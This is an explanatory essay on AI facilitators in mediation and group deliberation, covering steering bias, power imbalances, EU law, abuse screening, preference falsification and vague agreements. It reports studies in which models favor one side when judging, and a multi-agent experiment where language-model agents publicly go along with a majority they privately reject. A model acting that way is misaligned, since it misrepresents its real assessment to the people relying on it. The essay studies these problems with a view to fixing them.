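A facilitator's model may also have its own leanings. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded. When the models answered directly and could choose "debatable," they were fairly neutral. When they had to judge two opposing answers or take part in a debate, they favored one side much more often, even though the judges could declare a tie.

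Small changes in the instructions also mattered. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt offered neutrality as an option. The judges considered how well an answer was reasoned and presented, so a facilitator that chooses which arguments to include in its summary could favor whoever writes best.

A chatbot that gives balanced answers may therefore not be a balanced facilitator, because a facilitator chooses what to repeat, which is closer to judging than to answering. Developers should test a model in the role it will have. These results are from 2025, so newer models could behave differently.

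The evidence on political slant has the same limits. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), about 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On more than half of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and asking the models for neutral answers reduced the slant they saw. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the study is weak evidence about how models lean in late 2026. It also measured how people saw the answers, so it doesn't show whether the same models would move a group to the left while facilitating.

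### Ways to reduce steering

The simplest remedy is to rotate who speaks first across meetings so that the same person doesn't always have the advantage, but this doesn't help the party who speaks second in a one-off dispute. Garcia and colleagues suggest that both sides make a short statement before either tells the full story, and that the mediator invite both in the same words. Text-based mediation can go further. Adri, for example, takes each party's account privately before the two exchange summaries, so nobody has to begin by answering an accusation.

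Letting people correct summaries protects them from a facilitator that misquotes them or turns a claim about rights into a claim about needs. It works less well against the kind of steering in the charity experiments, where a summary could be accurate and still give one proposal too much attention. An AI could instead ask every member for a proposed split before repeating any proposal, then show all the proposals together. Corrections also take time, and some participants in those experiments complained that the summarizing facilitator interrupted too much and asked them to repeat themselves.

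Disclosure helps when a facilitator has a stake in the outcome or gives one party more help than the other. Operators should tell the parties who pays for the AI, what its developers rewarded it for and what its instructions are. Garcia and colleagues recommend that mediators announce when they plan to give one party extra help, so the other can object or ask for help too. In Sheila and Doreen's case, such an announcement might have prevented the complaint. But a developer can disclose only the biases it has found, and people can't easily correct for influence they don't notice.

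Developers therefore also need to test for steering. In a two-party dispute, they can run the same scripted conversation twice, swapping which party speaks first or has the more polished writing, and see whether the proposals change. For group decisions, they can randomly assign groups to discuss the same question with or without the AI, then compare what the groups choose as well as how much they agree. As in the experiment on AI-guided reflection, they can add a facilitator that deliberately favors one option to check whether the test is sensitive enough to detect steering.

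Such tests need a lot of people. Detecting a small effect on consensus takes about 260 groups, by the formula Parisi and colleagues used to plan their second experiment. Simulated participants would be a cheaper way to find likely problems, but developers would still have to confirm those problems with real groups. Collecting opening accounts separately is the easiest of these remedies to adopt. Testing matters most, because only testing can reveal a lean that nobody in the discussion noticed.

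### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some AI used in dispute resolution as high-risk. The high-risk category covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation or arbitration. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, alternative dispute resolution counts only when its outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative tasks, such as scheduling, are excluded.

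An AI arbitrator would fit this description. An AI mediator that tells the parties how a court would see their claims and helps them reach a binding settlement probably would too. It's less clear how the law treats a mediator that only asks questions and drafts terms from the answers. An AI that manages turns and summarizes a neighborhood meeting would probably not count as high-risk under this heading, even if it steered the group as the charity facilitators seem to have done.

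The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious, has applied since August 2, 2026 and also covers ordinary facilitators.

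## Unequal power in the group

An AI facilitator could pass every test for steering and still help produce an unfair result, because the people in a dispute rarely have equal power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of getting your way even when others resist. A manager has that chance because of rank, and ten homeowners have it over two tenants at a residents' meeting because there are more of them. People with money can wait for a better offer when the other side needs this month's rent. A landlord also has better information because they know what everyone in the building pays. Some people argue more fluently than others, and some keep quiet because they fear retaliation, like an employee who still has to work for the manager they would be criticizing.

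Experience is another advantage. The legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as debt collectors and large landlords, from one-shot players, who may go to court once in their lives. Repeat players know the procedure and can spread the cost of a lawyer over many cases.

Whoever hires the mediator has power too. An employer that buys an AI mediator for staff complaints chooses the product and writes its instructions. The employer could tell the AI to discuss schedules but not pay, and employees might never learn of that instruction.

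### Should a mediator help the weaker party?

Suppose a landlord comes to mediation with a lawyer, and a tenant who came alone starts agreeing to a repayment plan they can't afford. The mediator could say nothing, or ask the tenant how much money they have left each month after food and bills. Mediators disagree about whether they should ask.

Some argue that a mediator who helps one side is no longer neutral. The landlord agreed to mediation because the mediator promised not to take sides, and may walk out if that promise seems broken. The mediator may also misjudge who is weaker, since a quiet party sometimes has the better legal case. Others reply that treating unequal parties equally favors the stronger one. If both sides get ten minutes to speak and no help, the side with the lawyer will use its time better. A friendly session can make this worse by lowering the weaker side's guard,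 as in the course-credit experiment.

The best-known version of the second argument is Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), which criticized courts for requiring divorcing parents to mediate custody disputes. Grillo, a law professor and mediator, argued that a mother might be unable to stand up to her former husband, and might find it intolerable to negotiate with a man she was trying to leave. Mediators could make her feel selfish for refusing what they wanted, and could be biased without anyone noticing. Because no judge ruled on what had happened, she also lost the chance to have someone in authority confirm her account.

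Rosenberg, who had taught mediation with Grillo, gives the usual reply in *In Defense of Mediation*. He says that Grillo's stories show the worst mediators, and that judging mediation by them is like judging medicine by doctors who assault their patients. Most of the stories also came from a hybrid used in parts of California, where a mediator who failed to get an agreement could recommend a custody arrangement to the judge, a power over the parents that ordinary mediators don't have.

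Rosenberg also cites surveys in which parents who went through mandatory mediation were twice as likely to be satisfied with the process and the result as parents who went to court without it, and more likely to comply with the outcome. These surveys are good evidence against the claim that mediation is generally a miserable experience for women, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is unfair, because people can be satisfied with a bad deal if they don't know what they could have had.

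Rosenberg complains that Grillo faults mediators both for correcting a power imbalance and for leaving it alone. Faulting both may be unfair to mediators, but it suggests that neither choice is neutral. A reasonable middle course is to help with the process but not with the terms. The mediator can slow down, explain what a clause means, and ask both sides whether they could keep to the plan, without arguing for a lower payment. If one side needs more of this help, the mediator should say so openly, as Garcia and colleagues advise.

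### What claimants received in Albuquerque

Rosenberg also argued that bias is more likely in a courtroom than in mediation. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) compared the two using small claims filed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. The main analysis covered 306 cases that judges decided and 153 that ended in a mediated payment. For each case, LaFree and Rack divided the amount awarded or agreed by the amount claimed, so a $1,000 claim settled for $600 has a ratio of 0.6.

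Most of the minority claimants were Hispanic, and "Anglo" is the study's term for non-Hispanic white people. In mediation, Anglo claimants received an average of 70% of what they had claimed, and minority claimants received 42%. The gap was much smaller in court, where Anglo claimants received about 69% and minority claimants about 59%, calculated from the published averages.

Part of the difference came from the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more often repeat litigants, with lawyers and straightforward debts to collect. After LaFree and Rack controlled for such factors, the ethnic differences in court were no longer statistically significant, but in mediation minority men still received about 20 percentage points less of their claim than Anglo men. The gap for minority women, about 15 points, could have been due to chance. Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men when they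 brought a claim, and paid somewhat less when they were sued. This is evidence against a general disadvantage for women, at least in small claims, but Grillo was writing about custody disputes.

Two volunteers mediated each case, and the results differed with their ethnicity.

| Mediators | Anglo claimants: share of claim received | Minority claimants: share of claim received |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo mediators | 72% (46 cases) | 37% (18 cases) |
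| One Anglo, one minority | 76% (32 cases) | 41% (14 cases) |
| Two minority mediators | 61% (27 cases) | 50% (16 cases) |

With two minority mediators, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. It shrank partly because minority claimants received more and partly because Anglo claimants received less.

LaFree and Rack suggest three causes. First, the people being sued conceded less to minority claimants. Second, Anglo mediators seemed to treat a minority claimant's demand for money as more negotiable. Minority claimants dropped their claims altogether in 16.7% of cases, compared with 5.7% for Anglo claimants. In one vandalism case, Anglo neighbors had already confessed to most of the damage, but the two Anglo mediators described the Hispanic claimant as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbors work out what they wanted. Third, minority claimants more often accepted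 something other than money. One Hispanic shop owner, who had sued over a damaged silver buckle, said of such a settlement, "I was not happy with it," but still rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome. Her answer is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone.

The mediators had trained for at least 40 hours and had instructions to focus on the process and avoid giving opinions on settlements. The gap arose under the hands-off approach that is supposed to keep mediators neutral. Minority women whose mediators were both women did worst. All ten of these cases settled, nine during the session, but in the six that LaFree and Rack could analyze, the women received an average of 6% of their claim. Six cases are far too few to support conclusions about women as mediators, but they show how a mediator could settle every case by pressuring whichever party is more willing to give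 way.

The study is also limited to one city more than 30 years ago, and it leaves out cases that ended without agreement or with a nonmonetary settlement. LaFree and Rack couldn't fully separate what the mediators did from what the parties wanted. The study is still a serious problem for Rosenberg's claim about courtrooms, because the unexplained gap was in mediation.

### How the voting rule changes who speaks

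Equal speaking time is the easiest kind of equality for a facilitator to measure. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker tested what affects it in an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose a fair rule for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimous vote. They recorded each participant on a separate audio track so that software could measure how long each person spoke.

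If everyone spoke equally, each person would take 20% of the time. The table shows the actual averages.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

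Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for much less than her share of the time, and women caught up only when there were four of them. When decisions had to be unanimous, women in the minority spoke almost as much as the men. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because any member can block the decision, so the group expects to hear from everyone. Unanimity also helped a lone man, who took 28.9% of the time in a group with four women, so it seems to protect whoever is outnumbered, even if they don't need protection.

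People who spoke more seemed more influential. After the discussion, members privately named the most influential person in their group. A lone woman never came first under majority rule. In groups where women were outnumbered, a woman came first 25% of the time under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant add in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that outnumbered women under majority rule faced more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and that both the women and others then saw them as less influential.

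Each combination of rule and gender had only six to ten groups, so the individual percentages are uncertain. The participants were all white and non-Hispanic, and nobody moderated the discussions. But random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Albuquerque study.

Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they are a large majority. An AI facilitator could suggest a rule on this basis before a discussion starts. This might do more than prompting quiet people during it, since the charity facilitators did little to even out participation. But unanimity also gives a veto to anyone who benefits from leaving things as they are. A manager who is happy with the current schedule, for example, could block any change to it. Unanimity can also put a lone dissenter under pressure to give in so that the discussion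 can end.

### When an AI speaks for the junior member

Differences in seniority can silence junior members of a group even when they have plenty of time to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways an AI might help. They randomly sorted 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one on whom to promote to team leader and one on which contractor to hire.

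The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make a bold choice that would get noticed, so the junior usually disagreed with the other three. The seniors could also decide whether the junior got a bonus, though everyone actually received the same pay. The chat labeled every message as coming from a senior, a junior or the AI.

Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question about what the majority might have missed. In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which messages came from the junior. Only the junior knew that the AI could relay messages.

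The table shows the juniors' average results. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The study's evidence that relaying raised participation is weak. Juniors who could use the relay typed about 23% more than juniors without AI, but they didn't send more messages, and the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The drop in safety and the rise in marginalization were much clearer. Juniors with the relay were also less satisfied, while juniors whose AI only posted its own counterarguments were more satisfied than those with no AI. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

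The participants' accounts help explain why the relay backfired. One junior had expected that an opinion from the AI "would be more recognized," and felt intimidated when the group passed over it. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored one of the AI's own arguments, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior knew they had dismissed his or her own opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing who had written it.

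The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the public chat while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One said the AI had made their idea sound too formal. Another worried about who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

The counterarguments worked better because they made disagreement normal without attributing it to anyone. One junior said that when the AI dissented too, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." But neither version gave juniors much more power. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Juniors had sent about as many messages as seniors even without AI, so equal participation wasn't enough to give them equal influence. A junior who goes along with the seniors in public may still disagree in private, which makes the group look more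 united than it is.

Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, who argued for opinions the researchers had given them and had no real career at stake. Someone who could lose their job for speaking up might accept being ignored in exchange for staying anonymous. The experiment also tested only one kind of relay, in which the AI presented the opinion as its own. The opinion might be harder to dismiss if the AI said "a member of this group is worried about the cost", though in a group of four, the seniors could probably guess who the member was.

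For now, counterarguments are the better default. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short reply to each one before the group votes, so that seniors can't scroll past it. They also suggest letting people who use a relay edit the wording and choose when to send it. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) warn that the organizations that most need such a tool may be the least likely to adopt it, because seniors usually decide what software to buy.

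### Unequal access to AI, and unequal skill in using it

AI could reduce some imbalances. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can use a chatbot to draft a demand letter or practice an opening statement. But the landlord can use one too, and may get more out of it. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, a paper from the Resolution Systems Institute in Chicago, Sullivan, Shack and Henry point out that people differ in two skills: knowing how to ask an AI for what they need, and noticing when its answer is wrong, which often takes legal knowledge. A lawyer will catch a citation to the wrong state's law, while a tenant may read it out in the session and lose credibility.

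Giving both sides the same AI therefore doesn't make them equal, and the AI may not treat them the same way. Sullivan and colleagues cite a test in which a chatbot recommended a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer called Tamika and $82,485 for one called Todd. Newer models may do better, but an AI that advises people on how much to ask for could reproduce the Albuquerque gap before mediation begins. Developers can check for this by changing only the name or dialect in a case and comparing the figures the AI suggests.

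Cost could also divide people. Sullivan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system, in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a standardized AI process. The six community mediators whom Stephens interviewed also worried that AI would reinforce existing imbalances. A court could reduce this risk by letting either party ask for a human mediator at no extra charge and having staff help people who struggle with the software. It could also test the system first with people who have no lawyer and little experience with computers, since they will have the most trouble with it.

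### When a mediator should refuse or stop

Some imbalances are too dangerous for any of these remedies. Mediation assumes that both parties can freely say no, but a person who expects a beating for refusing can't. The American model standards for mediators require a mediator who learns of domestic violence between the parties to take appropriate steps, which can include postponing or ending the mediation. The same applies if anyone's conduct makes it impossible to mediate properly.

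Experts disagree about whether abuse should always rule mediation out. *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation* (2021) describes criticism of courts that order family mediation without regard to abuse. When Rosenberg was writing, California kept mandatory mediation but told mediators to see the parties separately if one had a restraining order against the other. Several counties also let people who alleged abuse bring a support person. According to Graham (2010) in *Law Review Article*, Mary Adkins of Yale's domestic violence clinic argued that many states should reconsider their bans and restrictions on divorce mediation in abuse cases. In *Mediation and Intimate Partner Violence*, the lawyer Pamela Cross points out that going to court can be dangerous too, and recommends that advisers explain every option and let the survivor choose. That seems right, provided the survivor makes the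 choice in private and can change it later.

Recognizing abuse is hard even for a person in the same room. According to StopVAW, a website about violence against women, women whose partners beat them may not look frightened in mediation, though they are constantly working out what will happen to them if they refuse a demand. An AI that reads only text has even less information. A sentiment model would classify someone's polite agreement to everything as a success.

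An AI mediator would therefore have to ask each party, alone and before they meet, about restraining orders, police calls, threats, and whether one party controls the other's money, phone or immigration papers. It should also find out whether the person can answer safely, since an abuser may be reading the screen or typing the replies. During the mediation, warning signs could include suddenly giving up something the person had cared about, a change in writing style, or an apology for complaining at all. None of these proves coercion, but each is a reason to pause and check with the person privately.

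A screening system will also make mistakes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 cases involve coercion, and an AI correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 real cases and 95 false ones, and miss 10. Because most flags would be wrong, a flag shouldn't end the mediation automatically or label anyone an abuser. Instead, a person trained to handle domestic violence should talk to the party and help them decide what to do. Because the AI would also miss ten cases, it should keep asking after the first screening and give everyone a way to stop at any time.

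If the AI announces that it is ending the session because one party reported threats, it could put that party in danger. It should give both sides the same neutral explanation, such as that the case needs a human mediator, and offer help in private. Until developers have tested these procedures with domestic violence specialists, they should keep AI mediators out of family cases and refer any other case with signs of violence or coercion to a person.

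## When agreement is only apparent

Agreement is only apparent when people accept terms they privately reject, or accept them sincerely but understand them differently. Fear is an extreme reason to accept terms one rejects, but people also do it to be polite or to get home. Apparent agreement is called manufactured consensus when the facilitator or the process produced it. An AI that selects a text by predicting who will endorse it, as the Habermas Machine does, can't distinguish reluctant from wholehearted endorsement, because both look the same in its data.

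### Yes in public, no in private

People sometimes express a preference they don't hold because of how others might react, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that when deciding what to say, people weigh their influence on the outcome, how others will treat them, and the discomfort of hiding what they think. In a large group, one person rarely changes the outcome, so the choice is between protecting their reputation and avoiding that discomfort. Speaking up also gets safer as more people do it.

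Suppose ten employees all privately oppose a new shift schedule. One will object regardless of what the others do. Two will object only after seeing two others object, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine objectors, respectively. The first person objects and nobody follows, so the minutes show nine people in favor. If one of the two employees who needed to see two objectors had needed to see only one, that person would have joined the first, and the others would have followed one by one until all ten objected.

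Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of their opponents. The theory is hard to test on past events, because people may also exaggerate how much they opposed a government once it has fallen. But a facilitator can still learn from it that a lone objector may be the only person who disagrees or one of ten, and that a show of hands can't reveal which. The same uncertainty applies when juniors are outvoted by their seniors.

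Researchers can observe both public and private answers more easily in teams of AI agents. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams of language models problems with a right answer. In each round, every agent posted an answer for the others and also answered a separate query, after being told that nobody would see its private answer. An agent withheld dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority but posted the majority's answer.

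The researchers also built a mathematical model of when a team can recover from a wrong initial majority. It recovers from even a very large one only if the rate of withholding is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is the chance that an agent that goes along in public also adopts the majority's answer in private, and γ is the net rate at which open dissent moves agents toward the right answer. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the team can recover as long as agents withhold dissent less than about 55% of the time. If a is only 0.1, agents who stay silent usually keep their own answer, and c* rises to about 0.86, so the team can recover from much more silence.

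Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. Teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their critical value, though this pattern was unclear on one of the four problem sets. Forcing agents to always go along with the majority almost eliminated the gain. Forbidding them to withhold helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and private.

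Most human disputes, such as a family's argument about a will, have no correct answer to check against, so the critical value doesn't carry over to them. The result about cohesion still gives developers reason to be careful about telling a facilitator to keep everyone working together.

### Harmony as a means of control

In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), a study of a Zapotec village in Mexico, the anthropologist Laura Nader traced the local courts' emphasis on compromise partly to Spanish missionaries and colonial rule. The villagers later used compromise to limit state interference, since the state had less reason to intervene in a village that settled its own disputes.

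Nader was more critical of the United States, where she saw "coercive harmony" in the movement that promoted mediation from the 1970s onward. In her account, the movement shifted concern from justice and legal rights to peace and efficiency, and made people who insisted on their rights look like the problem. People may then drop a claim because pressing it seems unreasonable, even if nobody threatens them.

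If 200 tenants complain about mold in buildings owned by the same landlord and each goes to a separate confidential mediation, most may leave with a small rent reduction and the feeling that someone listened. None of them learns about the other 199, and nobody decides whether the landlord broke the law. Each agreement could be sincere, but the process would still have kept a larger dispute from forming.

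Nader's critics can reply that a right is worth little to a tenant who can't afford to sue, and the Zapotec villagers she studied show that harmony can protect the weaker side. Her argument is most convincing where one party is in the same dispute with many people. An operator whose AI mediates hundreds of such cases could tell each tenant, without identifying anyone, that others have made similar complaints, and explain how to go to court instead.

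### Words vague enough for everyone to sign

Three roommates who can't agree on quiet hours might all sign a rule to "keep noise reasonable at night." They could still disagree about whether one of them can practice guitar at 9:30 p.m., because the rule doesn't define "reasonable" or "night."

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure how vague such a text is. They ask a varied group of people whether the text permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases, then score their disagreement about each case:

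d = 4x(1 − x)

x is the share of people who think the text allows the case, with someone who can't decide counting as half. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The text's overall score is the average across the cases.

Suppose ten people judge the roommates' rule. Five think it allows the guitar practice, none think it allows a party at 2 a.m., and eight think it allows a phone call in the kitchen at 11:30 p.m. The three cases score 1, 0 and 0.64, for an average of about 0.55. A ban on music and talking in shared rooms after 11 p.m. would score close to zero on the same cases. The roommates would understand what they had agreed to, though they might like the rule less.

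The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people may all support a law protecting an endangered species, one because they believe humans have a duty to nature, another because the species might yield medicines, and a third because they worry about the ecosystem. If they had to agree on the reasons first, they would not get the law and would probably quarrel. Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it covers.

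Diplomats sometimes leave wording unclear on purpose. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United Nations Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict." Arab governments took this to mean all the territories, while Israel pointed out that the English text didn't say "the territories." The two sides still disagree. But the resolution gave Egypt and Israel an agreed starting point at Camp David in 1978, and they went on to settle exactly what would happen to the Sinai Peninsula.

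In Northern Ireland, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 committed the parties to use their influence to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, expected the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to start disarming soon. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, said it had promised only to use its influence. The British government suspended the new power-sharing government in 2000 because disarmament hadn't begun, and the IRA didn't finish until 2005. Killings fell sharply in the meantime, so the vague clause probably did more good than harm, even though it led to years of conflict over disarmament.

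Dong and colleagues tested whether vaguer statements win more support, using statements from four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted the participants in each discussion into two opposing groups, and language models played the raters. Vaguer statements did not get significantly more support from the less favorable group in any of the four discussions, although Dong and colleagues had expected them to, and Konya and colleagues had worried that people agree more easily on vague statements.

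The researchers also scored statements that the Habermas Machine had written for groups whose members disagreed at the start. As the statements got vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed, so vagueness seems to have weakened support without persuading opponents.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The simulated raters' scores matched those of real people only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48), and the researchers had checked this on only one topic, campus speech rules. People who write vaguely may also write worse in other ways. The participants had little to lose by disagreeing, whereas a diplomat who can't sign an agreement may be blamed for a war. Still, an AI that drafts statements for the public shouldn't assume that vagueness will help.

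The harm done by vague wording is easier to see in contracts. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal in which an AI rated the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Given one contract that traders later disputed and one that they didn't, you could use the AI's ratings to pick out the disputed one about 75% of the time.

An agreement that leaves out the reasons is much safer than one that leaves out what people have to do. Roommates can follow a quiet-hours rule without agreeing on why quiet matters, but if the rule doesn't say whether they can play guitar, any disagreement about that will surface the first night someone plays. Leaving an action vague can still make sense if nobody has to act on it soon, everyone knows it is unsettled, and they accept some way of settling it later. It is dangerous when one side has to give up something it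 can't get back, such as its weapons or its apartment, in return for a promise that the other side interprets differently. Vagueness also favors whoever will interpret the agreement, which in a workplace is usually the manager.

### One word, two meanings

The roommates may suspect that "reasonable" will cause trouble, but in some misunderstandings neither person has any reason to suspect a problem. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, the modern version of Torch. The lead then expects the engineer to know the client's old code, which uses an earlier version written for the programming language Lua.

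Neither of them was careless, and a transcript would contain no hesitation or contradiction. Asking them whether they agreed would not have helped, because neither knew about the disagreement and both would have said yes.

The researchers define an illusion of alignment as a conversation that ends in apparent agreement although at least two participants would commit to different things on some issue at stake. In symbols, the hidden disagreements are:

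M = {issues x for which c_i(x) ≠ c_j(x) for some participants i and j}

c_i(x) is what person i would commit to on issue x. It depends on what was said, but also on the person's role, unspoken goals and the things they take for granted. If x is what the engineer should study, then c is "Lua Torch" for the lead and "PyTorch" for the engineer, so x belongs to M.

**Asking each person separately.** An AI reads the transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. For the Torch conversation, it could ask, "What will the engineer work through this week? (A) PyTorch tutorials, (B) the client's Lua code, (C) both." The engineer would pick A and the lead would pick B. The software only compares the letters, so no AI has to judge whether they disagree.

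To test how well models write such questions, the researchers generated conversations between two simulated people and planted hidden disagreements in them. The test used 300 of these. A model found a planted disagreement if one of its questions made the two people choose different answers because of it. The main measure, F1, combines two others:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the model's questions that reveal a planted disagreement. Questions that reveal a real disagreement nobody planted aren't counted. Recall, R, is the share of planted disagreements that the model finds. If a conversation contains four planted disagreements and the model asks five questions, three of which each reveal a different one, P is 0.6, R is 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. Asking about everything lowers precision, and asking only one safe question lowers recall, so a model can't get a high F1 either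 way.

The best of nine existing models, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5%. It scored 32.2% when told just to list the hidden disagreements, and 82.0% when given the participants' private goals and assumptions before it wrote its questions. The models therefore lacked information more than reasoning ability. A mediator who has held caucuses would already have some of that information.

Ambiguous words like "Torch" accounted for only 24.2% of the planted disagreements. Most of the others were about things like what would count as success, how much a promise covered, or who would do what and how.

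The researchers trained a small model, IoA-Prober-8B, to write better questions. It scored 51.8%, close enough to GPT-5.4's score that the difference could be due to chance. They then tried three models on 18 real working meetings, which averaged 35 minutes and were mostly about AI research and software. The 43 participants answered all three sets of questions without knowing which model had written each set. When their answers differed, each participant marked whether the question had revealed a genuine disagreement that the meeting hadn't resolved.

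The trained model found an average of 2.89 hidden disagreements per meeting, counting any that at least one participant confirmed. Stricter rules lower the average considerably.

| Who had to confirm the disagreement | Qwen3-8B (before training) | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

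Liu and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognize it. Together, the three models found 87 different disagreements, or nearly five per meeting by the loosest rule, but no single model found them all.

A multiple-choice question can also create a disagreement, because someone who has never thought about an issue still has to pick an answer and may then defend it. The researchers didn't follow the teams afterwards, so it's unknown how many of these differences would have caused trouble and how many the teams would have quickly resolved. The participants were also colleagues who wanted to understand each other, whereas parties in a dispute might choose whichever answer strengthens their position.

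The same check seems to help AI agents that work together. In one of two tests, two agents discussed a programming task before one of them wrote the code. In the other, three or four agents each held part of the information needed to solve a problem. After the discussion, each agent answered the same questions separately, and the agents then discussed any differences in their answers. The table shows the share of tasks solved by teams built on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

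| Check after the discussion | Programming tasks | Problems with divided information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents look for hidden disagreements themselves | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Questions from Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Questions from GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Questions from IoA-Prober-8B | 25.0% | 35.4% |

Extra discussion alone doesn't explain the gains. On the divided-information problems, agents that looked for disagreements themselves averaged more than seven extra rounds of discussion and improved little, while those that answered the trained model's questions averaged fewer than two extra rounds. Teams built on GPT-5.4 also improved, from 28.4% to 31.1% and from 66.2% to 73.8%. The tests are small, however, and the largest gain in the table is seven more problems out of 65.

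### Deals that last only as long as the pressure

People can also understand a deal, mean to keep it, and later stop wanting to. This happens when an outsider's rewards or threats made the deal worth accepting. Suppose a ceasefire is worth 40 to one side and going back to war is worth 50. A mediator adds aid worth 20, so peace is worth 60 and the side signs. If the aid stops, peace is worth 40 again and the side has reason to fight. It also has reason to fight if the aid continues but it rearms until war is worth 65.

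Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, tested this reasoning on international crises from 1918 to 2001. In the short run, mediation helped opponents find and settle on terms that satisfied both. In the long run, mediated agreements could be less durable than unmediated ones, as the mediator's influence faded and the opponents' demands changed. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarize the results as showing that mediated conflicts were less likely to restart in the first few years but more likely to do so eventually. They also mention an earlier study by Werner that found mediation had no effect on how long peace lasted, but an early gain and a later loss could cancel out in a study that looked only at the average.

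The long-run loss may arise partly because mediators get the hardest cases, which are more likely to fail anyway. But if that were the only cause, mediated conflicts should have done worse from the start. A stronger alternative explanation is that opponents accept mediators when they are exhausted. Exhaustion would keep the peace for a few years even without mediation, and the war could resume once both sides had recovered. Historical data can't easily separate this from the effect of fading pressure.

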